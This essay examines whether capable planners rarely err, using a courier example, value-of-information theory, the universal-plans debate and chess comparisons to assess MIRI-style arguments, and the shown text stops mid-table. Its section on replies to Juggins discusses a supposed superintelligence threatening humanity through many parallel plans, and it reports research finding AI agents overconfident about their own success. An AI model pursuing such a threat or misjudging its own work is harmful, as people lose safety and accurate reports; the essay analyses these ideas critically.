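# Limits of prediction for capable optimisers acting under uncertainty in open environments

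## Plans, predictions and kinds of error

A planner is anything that chooses actions by working out what they would lead to, such as a courier picking a route, a firm preparing a bid or a program playing chess. Some people expect that a capable enough planner would rarely err, because it could think of most ways a plan might fail and prepare for each. Others answer that no planner can foresee events far enough ahead, or list everything that might happen, however well it reasons.

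Part of the disagreement comes from the word "err". A courier may be late because of a traffic jam, a mistake in adding up the times or a closed bridge, and better reasoning would help much more in some of these cases than in others.

### The parts of a planning problem

Suppose a courier has to carry a parcel across a city. Route A takes 30 minutes on a clear road and 90 in a jam, and the chance of a jam is one in ten. Route B always takes 45 minutes.

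The *state* of the world is everything about it that bears on the task, which here is whether there is a jam on route A. An *action* is something the planner can do, such as setting off on route B. An *observation* is what the planner learns about the state, and it may be partial or false. The planner's *model* is its account of which states are possible, how probable each one is, and what each action would lead to. The *objective* is the standard the planner uses to rank the results, which for the courier is a short journey. An *optimiser* is a system that selects actions by how well they serve an objective, and a capable optimiser does so well across many situations.

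To compare two actions with uncertain results, a planner can multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add the products. The sum is the action's *expected value*. Route A has a mean time of 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 90 = 36 minutes, less than route B's 45, so the courier should take it. The statistician Leonard Savage gave this rule its standard foundation in 1954. He proved that anyone whose preferences among actions meet a few conditions of coherence chooses as if maximising expected utility (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Utility measures how desirable a result is to that person. The best choice also depends on the objective. If the client refuses any parcel that takes more than an hour, route A fails one time in ten and route B never does, so the courier should take B.

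A *fixed plan* is a single sequence of actions, settled at the start. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes such a rule as a table with one row for every possible history, which is infinite unless the length of the histories is limited. Carrying out a fixed plan without observing the system is *open-loop* control, and acting on observations of the system as it changes is *closed-loop* control. The chapter's example of a dung beetle shows how open-loop control can fail. The beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance of its nest, and if someone takes the ball away on the journey, it still goes through the motions of plugging the nest.

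According to a dynamic programming lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, open-loop control, which fixes every action in advance, does as well as closed-loop control, which responds to observations, when nothing is left to chance. The planner can then compute beforehand everything it would have seen. The lecture's example of the opposite case is a two-game chess match. Bold play wins or loses a game, timid play draws or loses it, and a level score leads to sudden death. If bold play has a 0.45 chance of winning and timid play a 0.9 chance of drawing, the player is the weaker side in every game. The best fixed plan wins the match about 43 per cent of the time, while playing timidly only when ahead wins it about 54 per cent of the time.

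### Two kinds of uncertainty, and open environments

*Aleatoric* uncertainty is what would remain if the planner had learned everything it could. *Epistemic* uncertainty is what more information or more thought would remove. The classification depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which people usually treat as pure chance. Someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the face with better than even odds, and the uncertainty would then count as epistemic. Similarly, a jam on route A is a matter of chance to a courier at breakfast but a known fact to someone watching the road cameras.

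Much of the machine-learning literature defines epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proved that this definition conflicts with the field's own way of measuring epistemic uncertainty if "more data" means more of the same kind of data. The counterexample has two regions and a hidden fair coin. Observations from one region are noise unrelated to the coin, while a single observation from the other reveals how the coin fell. A planner that samples only the noisy region still has one bit of uncertainty about the coin after a million observations, the same as before it started. Similarly, the courier could drive route A for years without learning whether a new tunnel is open, but could find out by looking at the tunnel once.

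*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource. This matters for claims about capable planners because thought and observation are different resources, and a planner may have a lot of one and little of the other. Researchers also disagree about whether uncertainty is reducible when the planner is using the wrong type of model. According to *Position* (2025), a position paper on language-model agents, one school calls this uncertainty irreducible because no amount of data removes it while the planner keeps that type of model, and another calls it reducible because the planner could change to a better type.

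An *open environment* is one in which things can happen that the planner's model does not contain. *NovelGym* (2024), a testing ground for artificial agents, contrasts it with closed worlds, where the agent knows every concept relevant to the task in advance. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme on the problem that defined novelty, according to *NovPhy* (2023), as a situation that violates an explicit or implicit assumption in the agent's model. Driving is an everyday example of an open environment, and Russell and Norvig chose an automated taxi for their discussion partly because new combinations of circumstances can always arise on the road.

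### Four things called error

Bad luck is a bad outcome from a sound choice. The courier takes route A, which averages 36 minutes, and meets the jam. The reasoning needs no correction, and a courier who reasoned ten times as well from the same information would have met the same jam. Russell and Norvig give the example of a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. They distinguish rationality, which maximises expected performance, from perfection, which maximises actual performance and would require knowing the outcome in advance. The courier could avoid every jam by taking route B each day, but the trip would take nine minutes longer on average. A planner with fewer bad outcomes may therefore be accepting worse average results in exchange for safety, rather than planning better.

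People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked twenty students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performed a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8 per cent of patients. Although the students knew these odds, they rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. Poker players dismissively call this habit "resulting", a term that the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) introduces to transport officials.

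Outcomes are still evidence in some circumstances. Baron and Hershey allow that someone who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably take a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. Repeated results can also correct a probability. The courier can learn very little from one jam, but forty jams in a hundred mornings would mean that the figure of one in ten was wrong.

Miscalculation is a failure to draw the right conclusion from information one already has. Suppose the courier knows that there is a match at the stadium today and that route A jams on four match days in ten. Route A then takes 54 minutes on average (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 90), nine more than route B. (The two routes break even when the chance of a jam is one in four.) A courier who takes A because they never put the two facts together has made an error in the strict sense, even if the road turns out to be clear. Thinking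 removes this kind of error when the calculation is small enough to finish in time.

A model can also contain the right possibilities with the wrong probabilities. Suppose there is no match, and the figure of one in ten comes from a log the courier kept over the summer holidays. In term time the true frequency is 0.4. The courier's arithmetic is correct, but the answer of 36 minutes is off by 18 minutes. More thought helps only if the courier already has a clue, such as a memory of when the log began and ended. Otherwise the courier needs observations that are informative about term-time traffic. If holiday traffic carries no information about term-time traffic, then by Young's argument another hundred holiday mornings would not help.

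In the last case, the model lacks the possibility that occurred. Route A crosses a bridge, and one morning the courier finds it closed. The courier's model had two states, a clear road and a jam, and neither describes a closed bridge. Lacking the possibility altogether is called *unawareness*. It differs from giving the closure a tiny probability, which would still enter the sum. *RAPid-Learn* (2022), a method for robots that meet such surprises, formally defines a novelty as a collection of objects, properties, states and actions that shares no member with those the agent knows. The agent can still compute a plan that looks valid, but the plan fails when the agent carries it out.

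The philosopher John Pollock argued in *Planning Agents* that plans sometimes fail because of false beliefs, but much more often because of incomplete ones. His example is feeding a cat. Opening a tin, filling a bowl and putting it down works unless the cat is chasing a mouse, comatose or frightened by the dishwasher, and the list of exceptions is endless. Early planning programs avoided this difficulty by assuming that the planner had all the relevant knowledge at the start and that nothing important happened except through its own actions. Pollock gives examples but no count, so his claim about frequency is a judgement, though everyday experience makes it plausible.

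The courier could probably have anticipated the closed bridge with more thought and no new observation, for example by spending an evening listing what can happen to a road. The definition in *RAPid-Learn*, however, covers only things that the agent can derive neither by reasoning nor from its past experience, so more thought cannot help the agent anticipate them. Only evidence can settle how many surprises in a real environment resemble the bridge and how many meet the stricter definition, and a good part of the dispute over capable planners depends on the answer.

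### What an observation is worth

If the courier can hear a free and reliable traffic report before leaving, the fixed plan "take A" becomes a policy: take A if the road is clear, and B if there is a jam. The mean time is now 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 45 = 31.5 minutes. The report saves 4.5 minutes on average, although jams are just as common and the courier reasons no better. This saving is the *value of information*. For a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about the average, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes the usual measure as the expected benefit of learning a fact before choosing. It is also the most that the decision-maker should give up to learn the fact. If listening to the report took five minutes, the courier would do better to leave at once. *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Open-loop and Closed-loop Control* applies the same reasoning to machines,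 which can do better by acting without looking for a while when looking carries a penalty.

Information has value only when it can change the choice. Suppose the traffic report is right four times in five, whether or not there is a jam. A warning then raises the probability of a jam from 0.1 to about 0.31, which is above the break-even point of 0.25, so the courier switches to B and saves 0.9 minutes on average. If the report is right only seven times in ten, a warning raises the probability to about 0.21, so the courier takes route A with or without a warning and the report has no value.

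It cannot, however, be worth less than nothing. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for someone who maximises expected utility, the expected result of looking at free evidence and then choosing is never worse than that of choosing straight away. Torsell sets out the proof, and shows that Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, had published a closely related argument in 1931, while Frank Ramsey had left another in an unpublished note. Write f(j,k) for the contribution to expected utility of taking action j when the evidence turns out to be k. Someone who looks first can pick the best action separately for each k, whereas someone who does not look must pick one action for all of them, and

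Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k).

The two sides are equal when the same action is best whatever the evidence, as with the courier's less reliable report. The theorem is about averages calculated with the planner's own probabilities, so a free report can still send the courier the wrong way on a particular morning.

Ignorance is not always an excuse. Russell and Norvig consider a pedestrian who crosses a busy road without looking and so doesn't see an approaching truck. The pedestrian didn't know about the truck, but crossing was still a bad choice because a glance would have given better information. Similarly, a courier who ignores a free traffic report and gets stuck in a jam has miscalculated, not just had bad luck.

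A worked example from the 1960s allows a rough comparison between the value of thought and the value of observation. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, reprint their separate papers on a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost may be anywhere from $0 to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from $0 to $2 million, with all values equally likely. The best bid, $1.25 million, wins the contract only three times in eight, so the best available choice usually earns nothing. Its expected profit is $281,250. Matheson then supposed that the company made a "complete analysis" of its cost, breaking the problem into finer detail and consulting the best experts. In his illustration, this raised the expected profit to $284,722. Perfect knowledge of the cost would have raised it to $291,667, and perfect knowledge of the lowest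 rival bid, on Howard's figures, to $562,500.

The analysis thus achieved a third of what knowing the cost could achieve, and about one eightieth of what knowing the rival bid could. Howard explained that knowing the rival bid was worth so much more because the company could use it to control the result, by bidding just below the rival. The case shows that a planner can analyse one part of a problem very thoroughly and gain little if most of the uncertainty that matters lies elsewhere. It doesn't prove anything about planners in general, because the numbers were invented for teaching and the "complete analysis" includes new information from experts as well as thought.

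### Predicting an outcome and bringing it about

On the evening before a delivery, the courier with the traffic report cannot say which road they will take, but can promise to deliver within 45 minutes because the policy meets that limit whether or not there is a jam. Without the report, a courier on route A can promise only 90 minutes. The ability to predict an outcome and the ability to bring it about can each exist without the other. An astronomer, for example, can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot influence it.

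Most ordinary action depends on bringing things about without predicting the details. Pollock gives the example of walking to the kitchen to make coffee. The walker decides where to put each foot along the way, as obstacles and balance require. The plan is only a sketch when the walk begins, which Pollock considers good policy for an agent that keeps receiving new information.

McDermott (1992), in *Transformational Planning of Reactive Behavior*, built the idea into a language for controlling robots. McDermott observes that open-loop control is feasible only with an excellent model of the world, which these robots lacked. Earlier planning programs were designed to predict every event that might break a condition the plan needed, such as a robot keeping a box in its hand, and to arrange the plan so that none occurred. McDermott's language instead attaches a repair to the condition. A sensor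 tracks whether the hand is empty, and if the box slips, for whatever reason, the robot suspends its main task, picks the box up and carries on. The planner still tries to prevent losses it can predict, if they are serious enough to justify the effort.

This kind of repair can handle causes the planner never thought of, because it responds to the empty hand, whatever the cause. It needs a sensor that registers the loss, a remedy that works, and enough time to apply it. A courier who discovers the jam in the middle of a road with no exits will still take 90 minutes, because it is too late to change route.

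## The argument that capable planners rarely err

McDermott's robot can recover from dropping a box because its program contains a repair for an empty hand. A planner with a repair ready for every way its plan could go wrong would seem to have little left to fear. People who expect capable planners to succeed almost every time usually rely on some version of this idea, though they seldom write out all the steps. In full, the argument is:

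1. A capable planner foresees the ways its plan can fail.
2. It finds a response to each of them.
3. It notices in time which failure is occurring.
4. The responses do not all fail together.
5. Therefore, it rarely fails.

Each premise can have exceptions, but the premises have to hold jointly, so the exceptions compound. Suppose a planner foresees nine in ten failures, has a response to nine in ten of those, notices nine in ten of those in time, and recovers from nine in ten of the ones it notices in time. It recovers from 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of all failures. To recover from 90 per cent, it would need to succeed about 97.4 per cent of the time at each stage.

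### Where each premise could fail

There are two objections to premise 1. In some physical systems, such as the weather, small errors about the present grow until a forecast is worthless, so no planner can predict these systems beyond a certain time. A planner also cannot prepare for a possibility it has never considered, though it can at least look for gaps. The forecasting company FutureSearch, in *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness*, reports that the best AI forecaster it studied tends to run a "pre-mortem", reasoning explicitly about why it might be wrong, before settling on a probability.

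One objection to premise 2 is that there may be far too many situations to work out a response to each. Some failures also have no adequate response, either because the disturbance is too strong for the planner to counter or because nobody can undo the damage.

For premise 3, the planner needs information that distinguishes one failure from another early enough to act. Results from control theory limit what it can achieve without that information. Current AI agents have a more basic difficulty, which is judging their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77 per cent success rate but succeeded only 22 per cent of the time. Estimates made before the task, with less information, separated successes from failures better than a standard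 review afterwards. An agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded has no reason to use even a good backup. The estimates matched actual success rates best when the researchers told the agents to look for bugs, so better checking might remove part of the problem.

Anything that defeats several responses at once threatens premise 4. Other agents are a particular worry because an opponent can deliberately search for a weakness the responses share.

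A critic could also accept all four premises but dispute how much follows from them, since small failure rates add up over a long project and extra ability may help little with some tasks. A defender could give up much of premise 1, because a planner that reacts fast enough can recover from failures it did not foresee, as the robot does when it picks up the box. The argument would then depend much more on premise 3.

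### How strongly people hold it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building AI far more capable than humans, comes close to asserting the first three premises. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) describes a "sufficiently large and surprising world that keeps throwing wrenches into existing plans". MIRI argues that a system needs general skill at anticipating and adapting to obstacles, and a disposition to keep pursuing its objective, to complete complex tasks over long periods in such a world. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* similarly argues that an AI must be robust to new obstacles to achieve outcomes.

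These claims are about what success requires, so they do not establish that a system with the required skills will succeed. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers some early evidence for the requirement itself. It reports that a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with agents' scores on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks. This strong correlation fits MIRI's view, but greater general ability could also raise both scores.

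*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, makes a much weaker claim. It calls an agent *efficient* relative to you if the agent makes no error that you can systematically predict. Even a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far surpasses humans, may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But you should not expect to know beforehand that its estimate will be 10 per cent too high, because it could follow the same reasoning and correct the figure. The entry's main analogy is with share prices, which are often wrong, though very few people can reliably tell in which direction. An agent is efficient in choosing actions if its strategy serves its goals at least as well as the best strategy you can think of.

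An efficient forecast can still be wrong every time. The courier's estimate of 36 minutes for route A is wrong every day, since the journey takes either 30 minutes or 90. But the errors average out to zero, and nobody with the same information could do better on average.

### Predicting moves and predicting results

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide intelligence into prediction and steering. Prediction is anticipating what one will observe, and steering is bringing about a chosen outcome. One can score predictions against reality, for instance by the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened, so good predictors with the same information tend to agree. Two skilled planners, however, may steer in quite different directions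 because they have different goals. Prediction and steering also overlap in practice. For example, a physicist who wants better predictions has to plan and carry out experiments.

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* uses the chess program Stockfish as its main example of steering. A person playing Stockfish 17 cannot predict its moves, because that would take at least equal skill at chess, but can easily predict that it will win. The paper argues that the same will hold for AI in the real world: as an AI gets smarter, its exact actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach whatever destination it is steering toward.

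Yudkowsky described this asymmetry in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He was too weak a chess player to distinguish the champion Garry Kasparov's choices from those of a lesser grandmaster, so he would have predicted the same moves from both. His belief that Kasparov was better meant that he expected Kasparov to win. He also imagined a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He could not predict any of the turns, but he was willing to get into the car because he was confident that they would reach the airport.

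A process can have unpredictable steps and a predictable result without being intelligent. In a later discussion thread, *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, one reader objected that nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, yet the share of heads in many tosses will be close to half. (In 10,000 tosses, it will be between 49 and 51 per cent about 95 per cent of the time.) Readers of the original post gave the examples of pinball, where the ball ends up in the hole at the bottom whatever path it takes, and a thermostat, which holds a room at 20°C although nobody can say when the heating will come on.

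Someone who knew the probabilities at every step for a coin or a pinball could calculate the result from them. Arbital's entry *Vingean uncertainty*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, explains why an observer's probabilities are not enough to do this for a chess player like Kasparov. Suppose that at each turn you give a probability to every move that Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated Kasparov in the 1990s, might make. An imaginary program called RandomBlue then picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. You have the same expectations about either program's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something better than you saw, whereas such a move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

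Yudkowsky wrote in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) that the more a superior player's move surprised him, the more confident he became of losing. A reader replied that surprising moves from a random player would make him more confident of winning. Surprise therefore suggests a strong move only to someone who already believes the player is strong.

The belief about Kasparov and Stockfish comes from a long record of games. Yudkowsky says the passenger has to assume that the friend wants to reach the airport, plans well enough and knows enough about the city. Critics dispute whether a planner can know enough about an open environment. The asymmetry describes how a capable planner's success would look from outside, but it gives no independent reason to expect that success. Reliable results are also poor evidence for premise 1, because a thermostat achieves them without foresight, using only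 a thermometer and a powerful enough heater.

### The arithmetic of backups and repairs

Suppose a client sends a copy of a contract with each of four couriers, and each courier fails to deliver with probability 0.2. If the failures are independent, all four fail with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 1 in 625.

Now suppose that the client has the wrong address 5 per cent of the time, which defeats all four couriers at once. To keep each courier's total chance of failure at 0.2, the chance of failing when the address is right must be 0.15/0.95, or about 0.158. The probability that all four fail is then

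0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158⁴ ≈ 0.051.

This is about 32 times the earlier figure, and almost all of it comes from the wrong address. Four couriers still fail only about a quarter as often as one, so the backups are useful. But a hundred couriers would hardly do better than four, and the client would gain far more by checking the address.

A planner's backup plans are especially likely to share a weakness of this kind, because they all rely on the same model of the world. Inventing more plans does not correct a mistake in the model. Testing the assumption the plans share, or finding a plan that works without it, helps more.

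Repairs matter most when a plan has many steps and every one must succeed. If each of 20 steps succeeds with probability 0.99, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. If the planner repairs nine in ten step failures, each step succeeds with probability 0.999 and the plan with probability 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98. A planner that repaired only the 66 per cent calculated earlier would reach 0.93. Longer plans need a higher repair rate to be as reliable. Over 200 steps, a planner that repairs nine failures in ten succeeds with probability 0.82, the same as for the 20-step plan without repairs.

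### Two replies to Juggins

In a 2025 blog post, Juggins argued that even a superintelligence would have to make mistakes while learning any radically new skill. Two readers answered with versions of the argument that capable planners rarely err.

One reader suggested that an AI might be able to threaten humanity without solving problems of that sort. It might only need to solve problems that a human could reliably solve given 1,000 years to think and then 100 simultaneous first attempts, only one of which had to succeed. The reader expected a superintelligence to work out such plans within minutes or hours.

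If the attempts are independent, 100 poor plans with a 5 per cent chance each will produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994. But if all 100 rest on an assumption that is false half the time, and each has a 10 per cent chance when the assumption is true, the probability of at least one success falls to about 0.5, even though any single plan still has a 5 per cent chance. The reply therefore depends on premise 4.

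The argument also depends on the planner finding plans worth trying. A speaker in a dialogue in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* says that the space of plans is exponentially huge and that most plans just don't work. If each of 100 plans had a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 1 in 10,000. The planner must therefore find better plans mostly during its 1,000 years of thought, when it can draw only on what it already knows. The attempts must also not interfere with one another, for example by using up the same materials or alerting an opponent.

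The other reader went further and predicted that mistakes would "almost completely disappear above a certain level of extreme superintelligence". Such a system, the reader argued, would fit simulations to its data. A simulation can consist of millions of identical objects that obey the same rules with the same parameters, so it has far fewer parameters to estimate than a model whose parts all differ, needs much less data and generalises better. The system could then use each simulation to build one that needs less computation at the next level, going from atoms to molecules, cells, people and the world. The reader allowed one exception, a still smarter superintelligence, because simulating it would amount to building it.

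This is a good argument about learning general laws. But to predict a particular event, a simulation also needs a starting state, and each object has its own, even if the objects are identical. A million identical balls in a box may obey a law with two or three parameters, but it takes six million numbers to describe their positions and velocities. A planner can ignore most of these numbers if it only needs the average pressure on the walls, but it may need a great many of them to predict where a certain ball will be. The reader also assumed that the real world has "the same shape as the simulation". That assumption fails for the courier, whose model omits the closed bridge, and running the model for longer would not reveal the closure.

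### Which errors the argument covers

Better reasoning removes miscalculation directly, whereas responses and repairs often leave an error in place and prevent it from spoiling the result.

The courier who follows a reliable traffic report is an example. This courier may believe that jams occur one day in ten when they occur four days in ten, but would choose the same road each morning either way and still deliver on time. Bad luck also matters less, because the courier avoids the jams that do occur. A possibility missing from the model is harder to deal with and requires a response as general as the robot's.

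Rarely failing at a goal is therefore different from rarely being wrong. A commenter on Juggins's post asks whether mistakes such as the flaw in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem do much to reduce humans' superiority over chimpanzees in a conflict. Such mistakes clearly have no bearing on that contest. The argument does not require a planner's predictions to always be accurate, but it does require that the planner can recover from its remaining errors.

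### Whether chess supports the general claim

Chess suits the argument unusually well because the rules guarantee much of premises 1 and 3. The opponent can interfere only by making a legal move, and the program can list every legal move in any position. It also receives each move as soon as the opponent makes it. The courier has no complete list of what can happen to a road, and may learn that a bridge is closed only on reaching it. Stockfish's victories are strong evidence that a program can find good responses among an enormous number of known possibilities, which supports premise 2. They provide little evidence about whether a program can foresee or notice failures when nobody has listed the possibilities.

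Some defenders use the comparison to make a narrower point. In a discussion of *Chess bots do not have goals*, one reader took MIRI's point to be that a superintelligence would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is among valid chess moves. The reply was that no training environment can be as complex as the real world. Even if the reader is right, relentlessness does not guarantee success, as the dung beetle shows when it keeps plugging its nest without the ball.

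A predictable victory also requires a game in which one side can outplay the other. Arbital's entry on Vingean uncertainty notes that in a very simple, closed domain people may already know the best play, which makes superhuman play impossible. In noughts and crosses, for example, anyone who knows the game well can draw against any opponent, however intelligent.

Stockfish can be wrong even about chess. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces that cannot achieve anything, while Black can safely move the king about for the rest of the game. A human can easily see that it is a draw. Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search reaches the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

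A comment titled *Generalisation isn't actually that important* argued that correcting this error would not be very hard if Stockfish were allowed to become slightly weaker overall, but that detecting such positions had not been worth the extra complexity. The post's author agreed that a fix was probably possible, but saw a deeper flaw in the way Stockfish evaluates positions piece by piece. In some chess puzzles a couple of hundred moves long, humans can see the solution because every move is forced, while computers fail to find it among the many possible branches.

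Arbital's entry on efficiency says that an ordinary player should not expect to find a better move than a modern chess program. The blocked position is consistent with that, but it shows that an ordinary player can sometimes predict an error in the program's estimate of who is winning. If the reader is right about the downsides of a fix, a program designed to win as many games as possible may do better to keep the error.

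Stockfish also works out most of its replies after seeing the position on the board, rather than preparing a response to every possible move before the game. MIRI stresses that Stockfish changes its plans immediately when someone puts an obstacle in its way. Its success supports premise 2 only if a planner may find its responses as it needs them.

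## How many contingencies can be planned for in advance

An agent can settle all its responses beforehand instead of finding them as they are needed. Schoppers (1987) proposed this for robots in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*. Planning programs of the time took a starting state and a goal, and produced a sequence of actions leading from one to the other. Schoppers's program took only the goal. Because it could not assume any particular course of events, it produced a *universal plan*, a policy that specifies in advance a reaction to every situation the planner can represent.

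In Schoppers's example, a robot stacks toy blocks while a baby wanders around, knocking them down or moving them. A fixed sequence of actions fails once the baby moves a block it depends on. With a universal plan, the robot looks at where the blocks are, carries out the action listed for that arrangement and looks again. It doesn't need to predict what the baby will do. McDermott's robot had a repair ready in case its hand was empty, and a universal plan extends this by listing an action for every situation.

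### Ginsberg's counting argument

Two years later, Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* that such a plan would usually be too large to store. He defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions that the agent can carry out immediately. This rules out "think about it and decide" as an action, because including it would turn the plan back into an ordinary planner.

Suppose the agent has n sensors that each read 0 or 1, and that every combination of readings can occur. There are then 2ⁿ situations. Ginsberg imagined storing the plan as a circuit of gates, each of which combines two binary signals into one. The sensors feed the circuit, and its outputs switch actions on or off. In the simplest case there is one action, and the plan only has to say whether to take it. The argument then runs as follows:

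1. The plan gives a yes or a no in each of 2ⁿ situations, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) different plans.
2. A gate has four possible pairs of inputs and can give 0 or 1 for each pair, so there are 16 kinds of gate.
3. Each of a gate's two inputs can come from any of the g gates or n sensors, and so can the signal that controls the action. There are therefore at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g+1) circuits with g gates.
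4. Each circuit carries out at most one plan, so most plans can have a circuit of this size only if there are roughly as many circuits as plans.

Taking logarithms to base 2, the number of gates must satisfy

4g + (2g + 1) log₂(g + n) ≳ 2ⁿ.

For n = 30, the right-hand side is about 1.07 billion. Each gate adds about 53 to the left-hand side (4 for its kind and a little over 24 for each input), so a typical plan needs about 20 million gates. Ginsberg put the size on the order of 2ⁿ, which ignores the factor of 53, but the size does grow almost that fast. Twenty million gates fit easily on a modern chip, but a typical plan needs about 10¹⁶ gates with 60 sensors, and more gates than there are atoms in the observable universe with 300.

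Using a slightly smaller circuit doesn't help much. Circuits of 10 million gates can carry out at most 2^(505 million) of the 2^(1,074 million) plans for 30 sensors, a tiny fraction.

Ginsberg also gave examples. Nine blocks that have to spell "fruitcake" can be arranged in more than 9! = 362,880 ways. A chess player who sees a way to win the opponent's queen can leave the rest of the game for later, but a universal plan must include a reply to every move the opponent might make instead. The baby is also harder to plan for than it seems. After the second disruption, a person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the best response could depend on where the baby is and whose baby it is.

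### Structure, memory and stored results

Chapman (1989) replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that the counting argument applies to any computation. By the same argument, vision would be impossible, because an arbitrary function of a million pixels needs an astronomically large circuit. Vision is possible because it is not an arbitrary function. Most combinations of pixels never occur, and a visual system can treat many of the others alike.

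Ginsberg noticed that the argument might seem to rule out planning as well, since a computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates. His answer was that people manage to figure out what to do, and that programs might do the same if the environment behaves predictably. But the regularities that make this possible might also make a universal plan small. A program k bits long can produce at most 2ᵏ different plans, however long it runs, so a typical plan for 30 sensors takes about a billion bits to specify in any form. A planner that does well with less is relying on regularities in its environment, whether it prepares its responses in advance or works them out on the spot.

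Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead to show how much such regularities can reduce the size of a controller. Blockhead copies a stack of labelled blocks, and Chapman ran it on a problem with 45 blocks and about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements. Its controller has 152 gates and acts correctly in all of them. The controller never receives a description of the whole scene, but it can place five markers on an image and check simple properties of the marked points, such as which label a block has. Blockhead marks the bottom block of the model stack and finds another block with the same label. It moves anything on top of that block to the table and adds the block to the copy. It then moves the marker on the model stack up by one block and repeats the routine until that marker is over empty space.

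The markers also give Blockhead a small memory, so it can act differently on two occasions with the same sensor readings. Ginsberg's definition does not allow this, because it makes the action depend only on the current readings.

Blockhead is a counterexample to the claim that a huge number of situations always requires a huge controller. It is weaker evidence about harder tasks. Chapman called the problem trivial and wrote the program in a day. Its 152 gates don't include the visual system, which read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation rather than from pixels. Ginsberg had already criticised Nils Nilsson's solution to the fruitcake problem for using sensors designed for that task. Most of Chapman's markers are more general than those sensors, but someone still had to know what to mark.

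In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) disputed the assumption that every combination of sensor readings can occur. If only w world states are possible, the average plan size grows in proportion to w/log w, however many sensors there are. Universal plans for the blocks world are much smaller still. With N blocks there are roughly Nᴺ states, but plan size grows only as N³. For nine blocks, ignoring constant factors, that means a plan size of 729 for 387 million states. The plans are this small because their rules use variables. A rule such as "if something is on the block you need, take it off" covers every pair of blocks, so the plan doesn't need a separate entry for each pair.

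Schoppers derived a general formula for this saving. If each action has p preconditions, v of which introduce a new variable with b possible values, the expected size grows as

(w / log w)^(1 / logₚ(p + (b − 1)v)).

With no variables, the exponent is 1 and the estimate stays the same. With three preconditions, one of which introduces a variable that can stand for any of nine blocks, the exponent is about 0.46, which reduces the estimate for the nine-block world from about 14 million to about 1,900. Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson point out in *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* that an object has a compact representation only if it has structure. For instance, the number of branches in a contingency plan may grow exponentially, but if many branches end in the same way, the planner can store each shared ending once.

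In an earlier reply, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, Schoppers (1989) described universal plans as a cache, a store of answers computed in advance. A larger cache takes more space but reduces the average time needed to choose an action. Schoppers rejected storing everything and storing nothing, and argued for storing more than Ginsberg would. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) accepted the distinction between plans that cover all situations and plans that cover only some, which mainly store the results of earlier planning.

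### Preparing for the likely cases

Even in the original article, Ginsberg did not claim that it was impractical to plan "for all the reasonably likely contingencies", or even for "vaguely likely" ones. An agent that prepares only for these must either replan when something else happens or accept permanent limits on what it can do.

A few situations can account for most of what happens. Suppose thirty things can go wrong on a courier's round, independently, each with a 2 per cent chance on any day, and the courier needs ten seconds to work out a response to each possible situation. There are 2³⁰ possible situations, but on most days at most one thing goes wrong.

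| Problems at once that the courier prepares for | Situations | Share of days covered | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 54.5% | 10 seconds |
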